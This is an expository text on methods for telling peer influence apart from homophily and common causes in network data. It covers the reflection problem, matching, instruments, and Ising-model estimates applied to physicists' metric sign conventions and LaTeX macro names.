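People who average past signals can get stuck more easily. If 60 per cent of signals favour option 1 and 40 per cent favour option 0, the long-run average is only 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1. The same calculation then requires c to be below about 0.29. In simulations where people averaged 200 signals, the figure was 0.37, presumably because the average sometimes rose high enough by chance to make everyone switch.

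The critical weight was about the same in random networks, networks with separate communities and networks with a few highly connected people. By contrast, when B spreads from a small starting group, the pattern of ties can determine whether it spreads. When everybody starts with the same option, each person sees all their partners agree, however many they have, and the signal reaches everyone at once. De Domenico and colleagues suggest that in very conformist groups, persuading well-connected people may work better than broadcasting, but these simulations did not test this.

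The model also leaves out influence through expectations. People in the model respond to what others have just done and cannot plan to switch together on an announced date. Under that rule, and without a large enough penalty, Swedish drivers would have kept to the left on 3 September 1967 because everyone had the day before.

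## Why agreement between neighbours does not prove influence

A week after Sweden switched to driving on the right, neighbours there drove on the same side of the road as each other, just as they had before the switch. Their agreement does not show that the new rule spread from neighbour to neighbour. It is easy to avoid that inference here, because strangers at opposite ends of the country also drove on the same side. It is much harder to avoid when different groups keep different conventions and people deal mostly with their own group.

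### Four reasons why friends act alike

*Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) starts from the parental question of whether you would jump off a bridge if your friend did. If Ian jumps after his friend Joey, Joey's example may have inspired him, which is influence. But the two may have become friends because both love roller coasters, and the same taste for thrills may make both of them jump. This is homophily, the tendency of similar people to form ties with each other. They might also be reacting to the same event, such as the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in November 1940, when jumping was safer than staying on the bridge. Or they may share a lasting influence in their surroundings, such as a village school that teaches diving from the bridge.

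If Ian jumps off the bridge because Joey did, stopping Joey will tend to stop Ian too, but under the other explanations it will not. Similarly, a reformer who converts a few people from convention A to B can expect their neighbours to follow only if neighbours influence each other. If they all learned A from the same textbook, changing the textbook would work better.

The real cause of neighbours' agreement may be missing from the data. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) describes two students who become friends because both have recently been injured, and then both gain weight. It would seem to somebody who did not know about the injuries that the weight gain had spread from one to the other.

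### Two schools with different textbooks

Suppose two schools have ten students each, and every student has four friends in their own school. The first school's textbook uses convention A, and the second's uses convention B. In each school, eight students use the textbook's convention, and two use the other convention, which they learned at home. No student has ever influenced another. The two students who use the other convention are friends in the first school but not in the second. Five more friendships link the schools.

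| Friendships | Number | Friends who use the same convention | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the first school | 20 | 14 | 70% |
| Inside the second school | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| Between the schools | 5 | 2 | 40% |
| All | 45 | 28 | 62% |

Ten students use A and ten use B, so 90 of the 190 possible pairs, or 47 per cent, use the same convention. Among pairs of friends, 62 per cent do, although no student has copied another. The difference is due entirely to the textbooks and to most friendships being within a school.

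Comparing friends only with other students at the same school removes the effect of the textbook. Within schools, 65 per cent of pairs of friends match, compared with 64 per cent of other pairs, so friendship adds almost nothing to the chance of a match.

If friends did influence each other, the two exceptions in a school would be friends more often than expected by chance. Each student is friends with four of nine schoolmates, so by chance the exceptions would be friends in about 44 of 100 such schools. If they were friends in 60, the textbook would probably not be the whole explanation. But the comparison rules out only causes that affect everyone in a school equally. The exceptions might have become friends because both had moved from the other school, or they might share a private tutor.

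It can also miss real influence. If the ten students had talked each other into all using A, every pair of friends would match, but so would every other pair in the school.

### The reflection problem

A researcher might instead compare many schools, to see whether students use B more when their schoolmates do. Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, which appeared in a journal in 1993, explains why this can fail. Let y be how often a student uses B and x the number of lessons the student has had in it. Write ȳ and x̄ for the school averages. A simple version of the equation is

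y = a + bȳ + cx̄ + dx + e

Here b is the effect of what schoolmates do, and d is the effect of a student's own lessons. The effect of schoolmates' lessons, whatever convention those schoolmates use, is c. It might be positive because schools that teach B a lot also own more books that use it. The last term, e, covers everything else and averages zero in each school. Taking the average of both sides over a school gives

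ȳ = (a + (c + d)x̄) / (1 − b)

so the average behaviour follows exactly from the average number of lessons. Putting this back into the first equation leaves

y = a / (1 − b) + ((c + bd) / (1 − b)) x̄ + dx + e

We can estimate d and the coefficient on x̄ from the data, but not b and c separately. Suppose both estimates are 1. Then b could be 0.5 and c zero, which would mean that students follow each other. But b could also be zero and c 1, and then persuading one student would not affect the rest. Larger samples would not help, because the two cases predict the same data. Manski compared the problem to watching a person and a mirror image move together and having to say which causes the other to move.

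If the researcher knows from elsewhere that c is zero, then b must be 0.5. Manski shows that this inference requires groups to differ in their average number of lessons and students in the same group to differ from one another. The researcher must also be right that e averages zero. If keen teachers both give more lessons in B and recommend it, students in schools with more lessons will use B more even when b and c are both zero.

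Cohen-Cole (2004) argues that the reflection problem arises only in the special case where people respond to a single group. If students also respond to a second group, such as a sports club, the behaviour of that group provides the separate variation that is otherwise missing. But the researcher must then know which groups each student responds to.

### Hidden traits

Data on individual ties and on the order of events might seem to solve the problem, since Joey's behaviour last month cannot be a result of Ian's this month. Shalizi and Thomas prove that it does not. Their argument has four premises:

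1. A lasting trait that the researcher cannot see affects who forms ties with whom.
2. The same trait affects behaviour.
3. A person's past behaviour may affect their present behaviour.
4. Another person's past behaviour may affect it too, but only if the two have a tie.

Joey's past behaviour is evidence about Joey's trait. Because Joey and Ian are friends, it is also evidence about Ian's trait, and so about what Ian will do next.

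Suppose that half of all people are curious, and that three quarters of friendships join two people who are alike in this respect. Curious people try out a new notation in 50 per cent of months and others in 10 per cent, and nobody pays attention to what anybody else does. If Joey tried one last month, there is an 83 per cent chance that he is curious. His friend Ian then has a 67 per cent chance of being curious and a 37 per cent chance of trying one this month. If Joey did not try one, Ian's chance of trying one is 27 per cent. Controlling for what Ian did last month would shrink this gap but not close it, because one month's behaviour is only a rough guide to a lasting trait.

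According to Shalizi and Thomas, influence can be separated from homophily if the measured traits carry all of the hidden trait's effect on behaviour, or all of its effect on who forms ties. Assuming that every effect is linear is not enough.

Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler, who reported in 2007 that obesity spreads between friends, tried to address the problem by using one-way friendships. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey does not name Ian, influence should run mainly from Joey to Ian, while a new fast-food restaurant should affect both alike. Shalizi and Thomas simulated 400 people who had no influence on each other. These simulated people formed ties with others who had a similar hidden trait, and preferred to name friends near the middle of its range. In about 77 per cent of 5,000 runs, the estimates still differed in the direction that influence would produce.

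Influence can also be mistaken for an effect of people's traits. In another of their simulations, people copied randomly chosen neighbours, and most ties joined people with the same trait. Choices were random at first, and the trait had no effect on them. After 3,000 updates, one option had nevertheless become typical of people with one trait, though at other times in the same run the association was reversed. A historian who found two groups with different conventions might therefore conclude that each convention suited its group, when both had spread by copying.

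### Reading hidden traits from the network

If people with the same hidden trait tend to form ties, the pattern of ties may reveal the trait. In the example of the two schools, a computer could sort the students into two clusters without knowing which school anyone attended. Shalizi and McFowland (2016), in *Estimating Causal Peer Influence in Homophilous Social Networks by Inferring Latent Locations*, prove that controlling for such estimated positions can give correct estimates of influence in a sufficiently large network. They assume that the ties stay fixed while the researcher observes behaviour, and also require that:

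- the network formed exactly according to one of two models, either separate blocks of people, where the chance of a tie depends only on the two people's blocks, or positions in a space, where people closer together are more likely to connect;
- the researcher knows which model is right, and also knows either the number of blocks or the kind of space and how distance affects ties;
- any lasting trait that affects behaviour is either fully reflected in a person's position or unrelated to it;
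- the separate effects on behaviour simply add up.

Real networks will rarely meet the first two conditions exactly. If ties and behaviour both depend on people's school and age, for example, the hidden position has a discrete part and a continuous part, and the proof no longer applies. Even when all the conditions hold, the bias in a network of a given size can be large if the hidden trait has a strong effect. *A Bayesian Approach to Estimate Causal Peer Influence* (Um, 2024) extends the approach to several networks and to non-linear effects, and allows for uncertainty about people's positions. The method still depends on being able to infer the relevant hidden traits from the network.

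### Matching people on their past

Another remedy is to measure as many traits as possible. In 2009, Sinan Aral, Lev Muchnik and Arun Sundararajan studied how a mobile service spread among 27.4 million users of an instant-messaging network. They used 46 characteristics to estimate how likely each user was to have a friend who had adopted the service. They then paired users who had similar estimates but differed in whether they had such a friend, and compared how often the two groups adopted the service.

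Suppose that 5 per cent of users with an adopting friend adopt, compared with 1 per cent of the rest. If 3 per cent of users who resemble the first group but have no adopting friend also adopt, the apparent effect of influence falls from 4 percentage points to 2. Aral and his co-authors found that earlier methods overstated influence by 300 to 700 per cent, and that homophily, the tendency of similar people to form ties, accounted for more than half of the apparent contagion.

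Shalizi and Thomas object that matching cannot remove the effect of a trait outside the 46 used for matching. Any homophily that remains is then counted as influence. If hidden traits make friends more alike, as they usually do, the matched estimate is best read as an upper limit on influence.

In *Bias and High-Dimensional Adjustment in Observational Studies of Peer Effects* (2017), Dean Eckles and Eytan Bakshy tested how well such adjustments work by comparing observational estimates with the results of a large randomised experiment on link sharing on Facebook. Without adjustment, the observational estimate was 320 per cent too high. Adjusting for age, sex and similar variables hardly reduced the bias, but adjusting for past behaviour closely related to the behaviour under study removed 91 per cent of it. Adjusting for more than 3,700 past behaviours removed over 97 per cent. This suggests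 that matching can work well, but few researchers who study conventions have such detailed records.

Researchers can also look for effects that should not exist. In 2008, Ethan Cohen-Cole and Jason Fletcher showed that common methods make acne, headaches and even height appear to spread between friends. Egami and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2021), in *Identification and Estimation of Causal Peer Effects Using Double Negative Controls*, use such false effects to correct estimates of peer influence. They studied the grades of 10,264 American school students. Friends' grades in a given term cannot affect a student's own grades in that term, because schools record both at once, so any correlation between them must have hidden causes. They then use the grades of friends of friends to help estimate how strongly those causes affect later grades.

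An ordinary regression with many control variables suggested that a one-point rise in friends' average grade raised a student's own by 0.176. The corrected estimate was 0.033, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.063 to 0.129. This suggests that most of the original estimate did not reflect influence, though it does not rule out a modest effect of friends. The correction is valid only if friends of friends have no direct effect on the student and earlier grades reflect the same hidden causes as later ones.

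### Friends of friends as a source of evidence

Yann Bramoullé, Habiba Djebbari and Bernard Fortin showed in 2009 that a network can solve the reflection problem. When everybody responds to one shared group, everybody faces the same averages. In a network, people have different friends, and some of a person's friends know people that the person does not.

Suppose Ines's only friend is Jon, and Jon has another friend, Kim, whom Ines has never met. Kim takes a course in convention B. If the course can affect Ines only by changing what Jon does, her response measures Jon's influence on her. If the course raises Jon's use of B by 10 percentage points and Ines's by 3, then each point of change in Jon's use changes Ines's by 0.3 points. Economists call Kim's course an instrument because it changes the suspected cause and affects the outcome only through that cause. The method cannot work where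 everyone is friends with everyone, because every friend of a friend is then also a friend.

The method's weak point is the reason Kim took the course. Egami and Tchetgen Tchetgen note that the method fails if the instrument is correlated with the hidden causes of friendship or with a shared setting. If Kim is curious, Jon and Ines probably are too, and all three may take up B without influencing each other. Bramoullé and his co-authors can allow for hidden causes that affect a whole network equally, such as a school's textbook, but not for traits that vary from friend to friend. The method is much more convincing if somebody assigned the courses at random.

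### Assigning ties or exposure at random

When people are paired at random, they cannot have chosen partners who resemble them. Bruce Sacerdote used this in 2001 to study first-year students at Dartmouth College, which assigned roommates at random. Roommates affected each other's grades and whether they joined fraternities and similar groups, but not their choice of main subject. Random assignment rules out homophily, but roommates still share surroundings, and a noisy corridor could lower both their grades. It also leaves part of the reflection problem unsolved, because a student may be responding to what a roommate does or to what the roommate is like.

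Researchers can avoid both difficulties by randomly changing one person's behaviour or information and then observing that person's friends, as long as the change could not have reached the friends in another way. The naming experiments described earlier come close to this, because the researchers assigned the ties and, in one experiment, also planted people who used a new name. Those results are therefore good evidence of influence, but they do not show how much of the agreement among real colleagues, who chose each other and may have had the same teachers, comes from influence.

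### Adding an unseen outside source

Where experiments are impossible, a model can include an outside source that nobody observes directly. Myers, Zhu and Leskovec (2012), in *Information Diffusion and External Influence in Networks*, did this for links to web pages on Twitter. To show that a simple count can mislead, they first marked randomly chosen users as having posted a link, until 10 per cent were marked. In about 30 per cent of cases, someone the user followed had already been marked, so the link seemed to have spread by contact.

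In the model used by Myers and colleagues, users see a link when people they follow post it, but may also come across it elsewhere. The chance of coming across it elsewhere can change from hour to hour but is the same for everybody. The chance of posting depends on how many times a user has seen the link, and can rise at first and then fall as the link gets stale. They fitted the model to 18,186 links from January 2011, and estimated that 71 per cent of exposures came through the network and 29 per cent from outside. The outside share was 47 per cent for political news and 18 per cent for entertainment.

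These percentages depend heavily on the assumption that outside sources reach everyone equally. In the example of the two schools, each textbook reaches only one school. A model with one outside source for all 20 students would therefore tend to count the agreement within each school as influence between friends. Twitter users who follow each other probably also read the same newspapers, so the 71 per cent may be too high.

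Piškorec, Šmuc and Šikic (2018), in *Disentangling sources of influence in online social networks*, ran three online surveys about votes in Croatia, with more than 20,000 Facebook users in all, and estimated how far friends or outside sources had led each user to register. If each active friend has a 2 per cent chance of bringing somebody in during a given hour, three active friends have a joint chance of about 6 per cent. If the news brings in 3 per cent of people in that hour, friends get about two thirds of the credit when a person registers. For two of the surveys, the estimates agreed with records of whether users had arrived through a link on Facebook or on another site. This check is imperfect, because a person may hear of a survey from a friend and then reach it through a news site.

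### Classifying individual adoptions

*Distinguishing mechanisms of social contagion from local network view* (Andres, Ódor and colleagues, 2024) tries to explain each adoption using only the records of that person and their contacts. It distinguishes three mechanisms. In simple contagion, each contact has a separate chance of passing on the behaviour. In complex contagion, a person adopts once a large enough share of their contacts has done so, which resembles the threshold in a coordination game. The third mechanism is spontaneous adoption, which represents outside influence.

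In simulations where the right answer was known, their methods classified about 70 per cent of adoptions correctly even without knowing the strength of each mechanism, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. They then applied two methods to the same 6,274 cases in which Twitter users had taken up hashtags of the French yellow-vest protests:

| Method | Simple | Complex | Spontaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
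| Comparing the probability of each mechanism | 4,440 | 1,447 | 387 |
| A classifier trained on simulations | 970 | 349 | 4,955 |

The first method attributes 6 per cent of adoptions to outside influence, and the second attributes 79 per cent. Andres and colleagues suspected that both methods failed to allow for the delay between deciding to use a hashtag and posting it. A classifier trained on simulations with such delays attributed most adoptions to simple contagion and the fewest to outside influence. That may be right, but there is no record of why these users adopted the hashtags. The three mechanisms also leave out homophily, so friends who joined the protests for the same private reasons could still look as if they had influenced each other.

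### Working out who attends to whom

All the methods so far start from a known network, but people may ignore many of their contacts. Kashaev and Lazzati (2026), in *Discrete Choice with Endogenous Peer Selection*, show how a long record of choices can reveal who attends to whom. In their model, people reconsider their choices at random moments. Each time, they notice some of their potential peers and take those peers' current choices into account. Suppose Kim switches from A to B while everyone else's choice stays the same. If Ines's chance of choosing B then changes, Kim is one of the people Ines may respond to.

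Kashaev and Lazzati separate how often Ines notices Kim from how strongly she responds by comparing similar people who have different numbers of peers. They assume that noticing one peer does not change a person's chance of noticing another, and that people respond to how many noticed peers choose each option, not to who those peers are. They apply the method to five fast-food chains deciding where to open and close restaurants in China, and find that the chains often overlook competitors and expand too much as a result.

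For conventions, the most doubtful assumption is that nothing outside the model changes several people's choices at once. If Kim and Ines read the same journal and it gradually changes its notation, Kim's switch will predict Ines's even if they have never heard of each other. The method also needs people to keep changing their choices. If everybody has used A for years, the data contain no switches, so a researcher cannot tell who would follow whom.

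## Measuring local and global influence with the Ising model

When people keep to one convention for their whole career, a researcher may have only a snapshot of who uses which convention and who deals with whom. The researcher can use the Ising model to estimate local and global influence from this snapshot. Ernst Ising introduced the model in 1925 to describe magnets. A magnet contains many tiny units that each point up or down. Each unit tends to line up with its neighbours, and an outside magnetic field pushes them all in one direction. The same equations describe people who play a coordination game and sometimes make mistakes.

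### From payoffs to probabilities

A potential links the two. It is a single score for the whole population that changes by exactly as much as a person's own payoff when that person changes option. In Game 1, the score used earlier for rings and grids is a potential. It gives 3 points for a tie between B-users, 2 for a tie between A-users and 0 for a mixed tie. If someone has two partners who use B and one who uses A, switching from A to B raises both this person's payoff and the total score of the three ties from 2 to 6.

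In Game 2, a tie adds 3 to the potential if both people use A and 2 if both use B. These numbers differ from the payoffs because an A-user who meets a B-user already gets 2, so switching to B gains them only 2 more. Game 2 therefore has the same potential as Game 1 with the two conventions exchanged.

Now suppose that people revise their choices one at a time and make mistakes as in Belloc and Bowles's model, where β measures how closely people follow their payoffs. If B pays Δ more than A, the odds that a person chooses B rather than A are exp(βΔ), where exp(x) means e to the power x. Compare two patterns of choices that differ only in one person, who uses A in the first and B in the second. If the second pattern is exp(βΔ) times as likely as the first, moves from one to the other are as frequent as moves back, and the probabilities stay constant. Since Δ is also the change in the potential,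 U, this balance holds everywhere if

P(pattern) = exp(βU) / Z

Z is the sum of exp(βU) over all possible patterns, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. For example, if two people play Game 1 with β = 1, in the long run they both use B 68 per cent of the time, both use A 25 per cent, and differ the other 7 per cent. In Game 2 they both use A 68 per cent of the time.

To get the Ising model, write each person's choice as x = +1 or x = −1. Apart from a constant that makes no difference, the exponent becomes

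J × (sum of x₁x₂ over all ties) + B × (sum of x over all people)

The coupling, J, is the pull towards agreement along each tie. The field, B, is a pull towards +1 that does not depend on what the neighbours do. (Physicists use the letter B for magnetic fields. In the formulas that follow it always means the field, not convention B.)

Zimmaro, Galam and Javarone (2024), in *Asymmetric games on networks*, give formulas for both numbers. In the notation used earlier for payoffs, with β = 1 and +1 standing for convention B, they are

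J = ((a − c) + (d − b)) / 4

field per partner = ((d − b) − (a − c)) / 4

Both games have a coupling of 1.25. The field is +0.25 per partner in Game 1 and −0.25 in Game 2.

### What J and B can't tell us

The field in Game 2 points towards A, although everybody would be better off with B. The field follows risk dominance because people compare their own payoffs and ignore how their choice affects their partners. So even a researcher who estimated the coupling J and the field B perfectly would not know whether a population was stuck with an inferior convention, because data from Game 2 would look just like data from Game 1 with the labels swapped.

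J and B also don't correspond exactly to local and global influence. In Game 1, a fine of 1 for each use of A raises the field per partner from 0.25 to 0.75 and leaves J unchanged, as one would expect of a law. But if A-users impose a penalty of 1 on each B-user they meet, J rises to 1.5 and the field falls to zero, even though the penalty works only through contact.

According to Zimmaro and colleagues, a game on a network has a potential only if the gain from agreement, (a − c) + (d − b), is the same for every player. If Ann wants to match Bob and Bob wants to differ from Ann, one of them will always want to switch, so no single score can rise with both their payoffs.

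People may still prefer different options. Zimmaro and colleagues consider a large, fully mixed population in which 40 per cent favour one option and 60 per cent the other. When two people choose the same option, each earns 1 if it is their favourite and S if it is not. If everyone starts with their favourite, a member of the minority earns 0.4 on average by keeping it and 0.6 × S by switching, so the minority switches once S exceeds two thirds. People's choices in a group are then a poor guide to what they would choose on their own.

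### Estimating J and B from one snapshot

In the Ising model, the probability that a person chooses +1, given everyone else's choices, is

1 / (1 + exp(−2h)), with h = J × (sum of neighbours' choices) + B

Suppose that J is 0.2, B is −0.4, and four of a person's five neighbours chose +1 while the other chose −1. The neighbours' choices sum to +3, so h is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and the probability that the person chooses +1 is about 0.60. Without the neighbours' influence, it would be 0.31. If four of the five had chosen −1 instead, it would be 0.12.

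The usual way to fit a statistical model is to find the parameter values that make the observed pattern most likely. That requires computing Z, a sum with one term for every possible pattern. For 2,277 people, the number of terms has 686 digits. *Robust Estimation for Dependent Binary Network Data* (Liu, Mukherjee and Ghosh, 2025) describes the standard way to avoid computing Z, proposed by the statistician Julian Besag. This method multiplies the probabilities of each person's choice given everyone else's, and finds the J and B that make the product largest. The product, called the pseudo-likelihood, does not contain Z.

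In practice, this is a logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, as Bae, Bocchi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning and Testing Inverse Statistical Problems For Interacting Systems Undergoing Phase Transition*. Suppose 60 per cent of people whose neighbours' choices sum to +3 choose +1, compared with 12 per cent of people whose neighbours' choices sum to −3. The logarithm of the odds is about 0.4 in the first group and −2 in the second. The model sets this logarithm equal to 2h, so h is 0.2 in the first group and −1 in the second. Dividing the difference of 1.2 by the difference of 6 between the neighbours' sums gives J = 0.2, and the midpoint of the two h values gives B = −0.4.

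The calculation works because the two groups have different neighbours. If everyone had so many partners that they all saw the same mix, h would be the same for everyone and we could not separate the coupling from the field, a difficulty close to the reflection problem. For example, if 65 per cent of people choose +1, the average choice is 0.3, which requires an h of about 0.31. If the coupling applies to the average of the partners' choices, a coupling of 0.5 with a field of 0.16 gives this h, and so does a coupling of 1 with a field of 0.01.

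Ghosal and Mukherjee (2018), in *Joint estimation of parameters in Ising model*, work out when one snapshot is enough to estimate both numbers. If the network is known and the model is correct, a snapshot of a large enough population is sufficient as long as the number of partners per person stays limited. When people have very many partners, estimation is still possible if some have clearly more than others, but it is impossible on a dense random network where every pair has the same chance of a tie. Networks of co-authors are usually sparse and uneven, which suits the method. Liu and colleagues write that even a few wrong records can badly distort the pseudo-likelihood estimate, and they propose a version that gives less weight to choices that are very unlikely under the model.

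### The same pattern from three causes

An Ising model can fit the data perfectly even if people don't influence each other. Kruis and Maris (2016) prove in *Three representations of the Ising model* that mutual influence, a hidden common cause and selection can all produce exactly the same Ising probabilities.

| | Both +1 | Both −1 | Different |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Share of pairs** | 34% | 34% | 32% |

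Mutual influence with J = 0.38 and no field gives these figures, but so does a hidden cause. Suppose that half the pairs learned from a teacher whose students choose +1 with a probability of 80 per cent, and the other half from one whose students do so with a probability of 20 per cent. Both members of a pair then choose +1 in 64 per cent of cases under the first teacher and 4 per cent under the second, which averages to 34 per cent, although neither member has influenced the other. Alternatively, everyone could choose by tossing a coin, but pairs who disagree finish a joint paper only 47 per cent as often as pairs who agree. A researcher who finds pairs through their joint papers would then see the same table.

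*Reconciling Latent Variables and Networks* (Kistermann, Marsman and colleagues, 2026) reviews many such equivalences in psychology, where researchers have long argued over whether symptoms of depression share a cause or cause each other. Bae and colleagues warn that a method can give "good parameter estimates... but for the wrong theory." The evidence for influence has to come from how researchers collected the data and which other explanations they ruled out.

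### Plus or minus in the equations of relativity

Gautheron applied the model to the two sign conventions in relativity. Physicists describe the geometry of space and time with a table of numbers, the metric, which has one entry for time and three for space. In the "mostly minus" convention, the time entry is positive and the others are negative. In "mostly plus", the signs are reversed. Each has small practical advantages. Mostly minus, for instance, avoids a minus sign in calculations of proper time, the time a moving clock shows.

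Gautheron searched the source files of physics papers for phrases and formulas that reveal which sign convention a paper uses, and could classify 22,500 papers in four research areas. He then inferred each author's preference from their solo papers. This is the best feature of the study, because a joint paper would make co-authors appear to share a preference even if they had argued about the signs. Most authors used the same convention in nearly all their solo papers, though some occasionally adapted to the area they were writing for.

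Co-authors tended to prefer the same convention. Gautheron scored each pair +1 if they agreed and −1 if they did not, giving more weight to pairs who had worked together more. The average score was 0.32, compared with the 0.10 expected if everyone had chosen at random in proportion to how common each convention was. This means that about 66 per cent of pairs agreed, after weighting, compared with 55 per cent by chance.

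To find out why, he fitted an Ising model to 2,277 authors, with one coupling for the co-author network and a separate field for each research area. A positive field favours the mostly-plus convention. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the formula for a single person's choice to his estimates.

| Research area | Field | Chance of preferring mostly plus if co-authors are evenly split |
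|---|---|---|
| Phenomenology, which links theory to experiments | −0.86 | 15% |
| Astrophysics | −0.60 | 23% |
| High-energy theory | −0.22 | 39% |
| General relativity and quantum cosmology | +0.075, possibly zero | 54% |

The coupling was 0.013, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.009 to 0.017. It looks tiny partly because each joint paper gives an author only one unit of weight, split equally among the co-authors. To cancel the field, an author in high-energy theory would need about 17 more units of weight from mostly-plus co-authors than from mostly-minus ones, and an author in phenomenology about 66 more.

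Physicists may also pick up a convention from papers they read. When Gautheron added a second coupling for citations, the one for co-authors fell to 0.0095, though both were clearly above zero. In this model, local influence reversed the pull of the research area for 7 per cent of authors, with an interval from 3 to 15 per cent. The model predicted 67.7 per cent of authors' preferences correctly from their research area alone. Adding co-authors and citations raised this to 70.2 per cent, or about 57 more authors. Gautheron concludes that local and global influence both matter, but that global influence matters more.

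### How far to trust the two numbers

A research area contains many specialities. If people who study black holes mostly write with each other and share a convention, this may appear in the model as influence between co-authors. Gautheron checked for this by training a program to predict the convention from a paper's abstract. It was right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for a program that used only the four areas, and he takes this to exclude the problem. That conclusion seems too strong. The two tests predict different things, but the gain of three percentage points is about as large as the gain from including local influence in the main model. An abstract also reveals little about where its author studied or which textbook they used, and people who trained together often write together.

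Homophily could raise the coupling too. Gautheron remarks that it should be easier to work with people who use the same signs. His data record one preference per author and combine collaborations from many years into one network, so they cannot show whether two people agreed before they met.

Many authors are missing because they never wrote a solo paper with a recognisable convention. Gautheron left them out of the sums. In simulations, estimates with such gaps still rose and fell with the true coupling, but were less accurate. If a senior physicist with no solo papers taught two juniors the same convention, the juniors may seem to have influenced each other. But some of the missing authors may never use the metric, in which case they probably have little influence on anyone's choice of sign.

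The field is harder to interpret. It is "global" only in the sense that everyone in a research area gets the same push, wherever they are in the network. A shared textbook would have this effect, but so would a practical advantage of one convention for that area's problems. The field could also include the effect of conversations at seminars and conferences, which are local but don't show up in lists of authors. Gautheron accepts that the area effects may reflect unrecorded social ties, and that nobody can separate the two if ties and areas coincide completely. The estimates therefore support only the claim that co-authorship and citations explain much less of the pattern than research area does, and don't show that most physicists learned their sign convention from books.

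### Three ways to acquire a preference

The Ising model also assumes that people keep revising their choices, whereas physicists seem to settle on one early. Gautheron asks which of three more realistic processes would lead to the same estimates of J and the fields, rather than treating the model as a literal account of physicists' behavior.

In the first process, authors start with random preferences and reconsider them 50 times, weighing disagreement with co-authors, the inconvenience of switching and the fit with their research areas. In the second, each author adopts a convention at the start of their career, as they might from the textbooks of the time, with a probability that depends on the research area and the year. In the third, authors copy their first co-author if they can and otherwise pick up a preference as in the second process, but only about 10 per cent end up copying anybody.

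Gautheron simulated each process many times on the real network and fitted the Ising model to the results. The second process produced too little coupling to match the data, so a purely global explanation seems to fail. The third did slightly better than the first, but this is weak evidence for it because the fitted values overlap and the method sometimes attributes simulated data to the wrong process. Gautheron notes that checking how often authors agree with their first co-author would be more direct. Hidden specialities could also have raised the real coupling above what the second process can produce, which would weaken the argument against that process.

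### Who gets their way in a joint paper

Co-authors who disagree still have to choose one convention for their paper. Gautheron found 214 papers whose authors had conflicting preferences in their solo work, 182 of which had two authors. He compared several rules for making the choice, including a majority vote, a coin toss, following the custom of the research area, and letting one author decide.

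A model in which one author decides fitted best, even for papers with three or more authors, where a vote was possible. In two-author papers the last author usually got their way, and the probability that the first author had more say was under 1 per cent. Larger teams showed the same tendency, but too weakly to be sure of it. When two authors disagree, any outcome will suit one of them, so comparing the first and last authors is more informative than finding that one author decided.

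Gautheron links the result to seniority. The last author had the longer career in 54 per cent of two-author papers and the first author in 40 per cent, which is only a moderate difference. Also, 79 per cent of two-author papers list their authors alphabetically, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance, so in many papers the last author is just the one whose name comes later in the alphabet. Comparing career lengths within the 182 papers would test the explanation better.

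Rotabi, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Kleinberg (2017), in *Competition and Selection Among Conventions*, found that experience can work in either direction. They studied about a million papers from 1991 to 2015, many of them written in LaTeX, a typesetting language that lets authors define their own abbreviations, called macros. For the symbol for the real numbers, one author may type "R" and another "Reals". Readers can't tell which was used, because the printed page is identical.

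Rotabi and colleagues looked for pairs who had used different names for the same macro before writing their first paper together. In 1,574 such cases, the joint paper more often used the name from the less experienced author, meaning the one with fewer earlier papers, and this advantage grew with the gap in experience. The researchers suggest that junior authors do more of the typing. They also compared habits in titles, which everyone sees, such as using a colon or a question mark. The more experienced author's habits prevailed in about 57 per cent of these comparisons. When the choice was barely visible, such as which form of epsilon to print, the less experienced author's habit prevailed 60 per cent of the time.

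A sign convention is visible to every reader and affects the whole calculation, so Gautheron's result fits the pattern for titles. The result also means that a junior physicist may do most of the algebra using a convention they would not have chosen.

The macros are also useful for research because two names for the same macro do the same job, whereas sign conventions may suit some topics better than others. Rotabi and colleagues tried to predict which of two competing names would take over. Features such as length and capital letters did no better than guessing, but predictions based on the experience of each name's new users were 60 per cent accurate. Names that took over tended to start among less experienced authors and then spread to more experienced ones. But personal contact need not be the reason. Rotabi and colleagues point out that one name can overtake another simply because its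 users become more numerous, even if the two groups never meet.

Gautheron used macros to show that coupling can occur between choices rather than between people. He took ten naming choices from 77,000 papers and fitted an Ising model with those choices as its units. Authors who used one style to shorten the command that begins an equation strongly tended to use the same style for the command that ends it. The Ising model therefore describes consistency within one person's habits as well as influence between people.

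### Following opinions from week to week

A snapshot cannot show whether people move towards their neighbours. In *Inferring the microscopic mechanisms of opinion dynamics using a kinetic Ising model*, Achitouv, Chavalarias and Lahoche (2026) tried to measure this movement in the climate change debate on Twitter. A kinetic Ising model predicts each person's next choice from the present state of the network. The statistical problem is the same as for conventions, although opinions about climate change are not conventions in Lewis's sense.

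The data cover 2022 and include 32.1 million retweets. Achitouv and colleagues built a network of who retweeted whom for each three-week window, moving the window forward one week at a time. They classified 165,400 accounts as accepting climate change (+1) or denying it (−1). Their simplest model predicts an account's opinion the next week from a general field and the average opinion of its neighbours. The other models add some form of persistence, the tendency to keep one's current opinion.

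| Model | Average log-loss |
|---|---|
| Field and neighbours only | 0.1103 |
| Separate field and coupling for each side | 0.1048 |
| Field, neighbours and equal persistence for all | 0.1056 |
| Field, neighbours and more persistence for well-connected accounts | 0.1034 |

Log-loss measures how much probability a model assigned to what actually happened, and lower is better. The last model did best. The coupling was positive in all four models, but largest in the one without persistence. Someone who denies climate change today mostly has neighbours who also deny it, and will probably still deny it next week. If a model leaves out the person's own current opinion, its estimate of the neighbours' influence will include this persistence. Studies of conventions face the same risk, since switching costs and habit also make people repeat their past choices.

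All four models include the neighbours, so it is hard to say how much the neighbours add. A rule that ignored other accounts and gave every account the same chance of keeping its opinion would score 0.117 if 2.5 per cent of accounts changed sides in a week, as they did early in the year, and 0.069 if 1.3 per cent did, as in the summer. The four models' averages lie between these figures. Fitting a model with persistence but no coupling to the same weeks would show how much the neighbours add.

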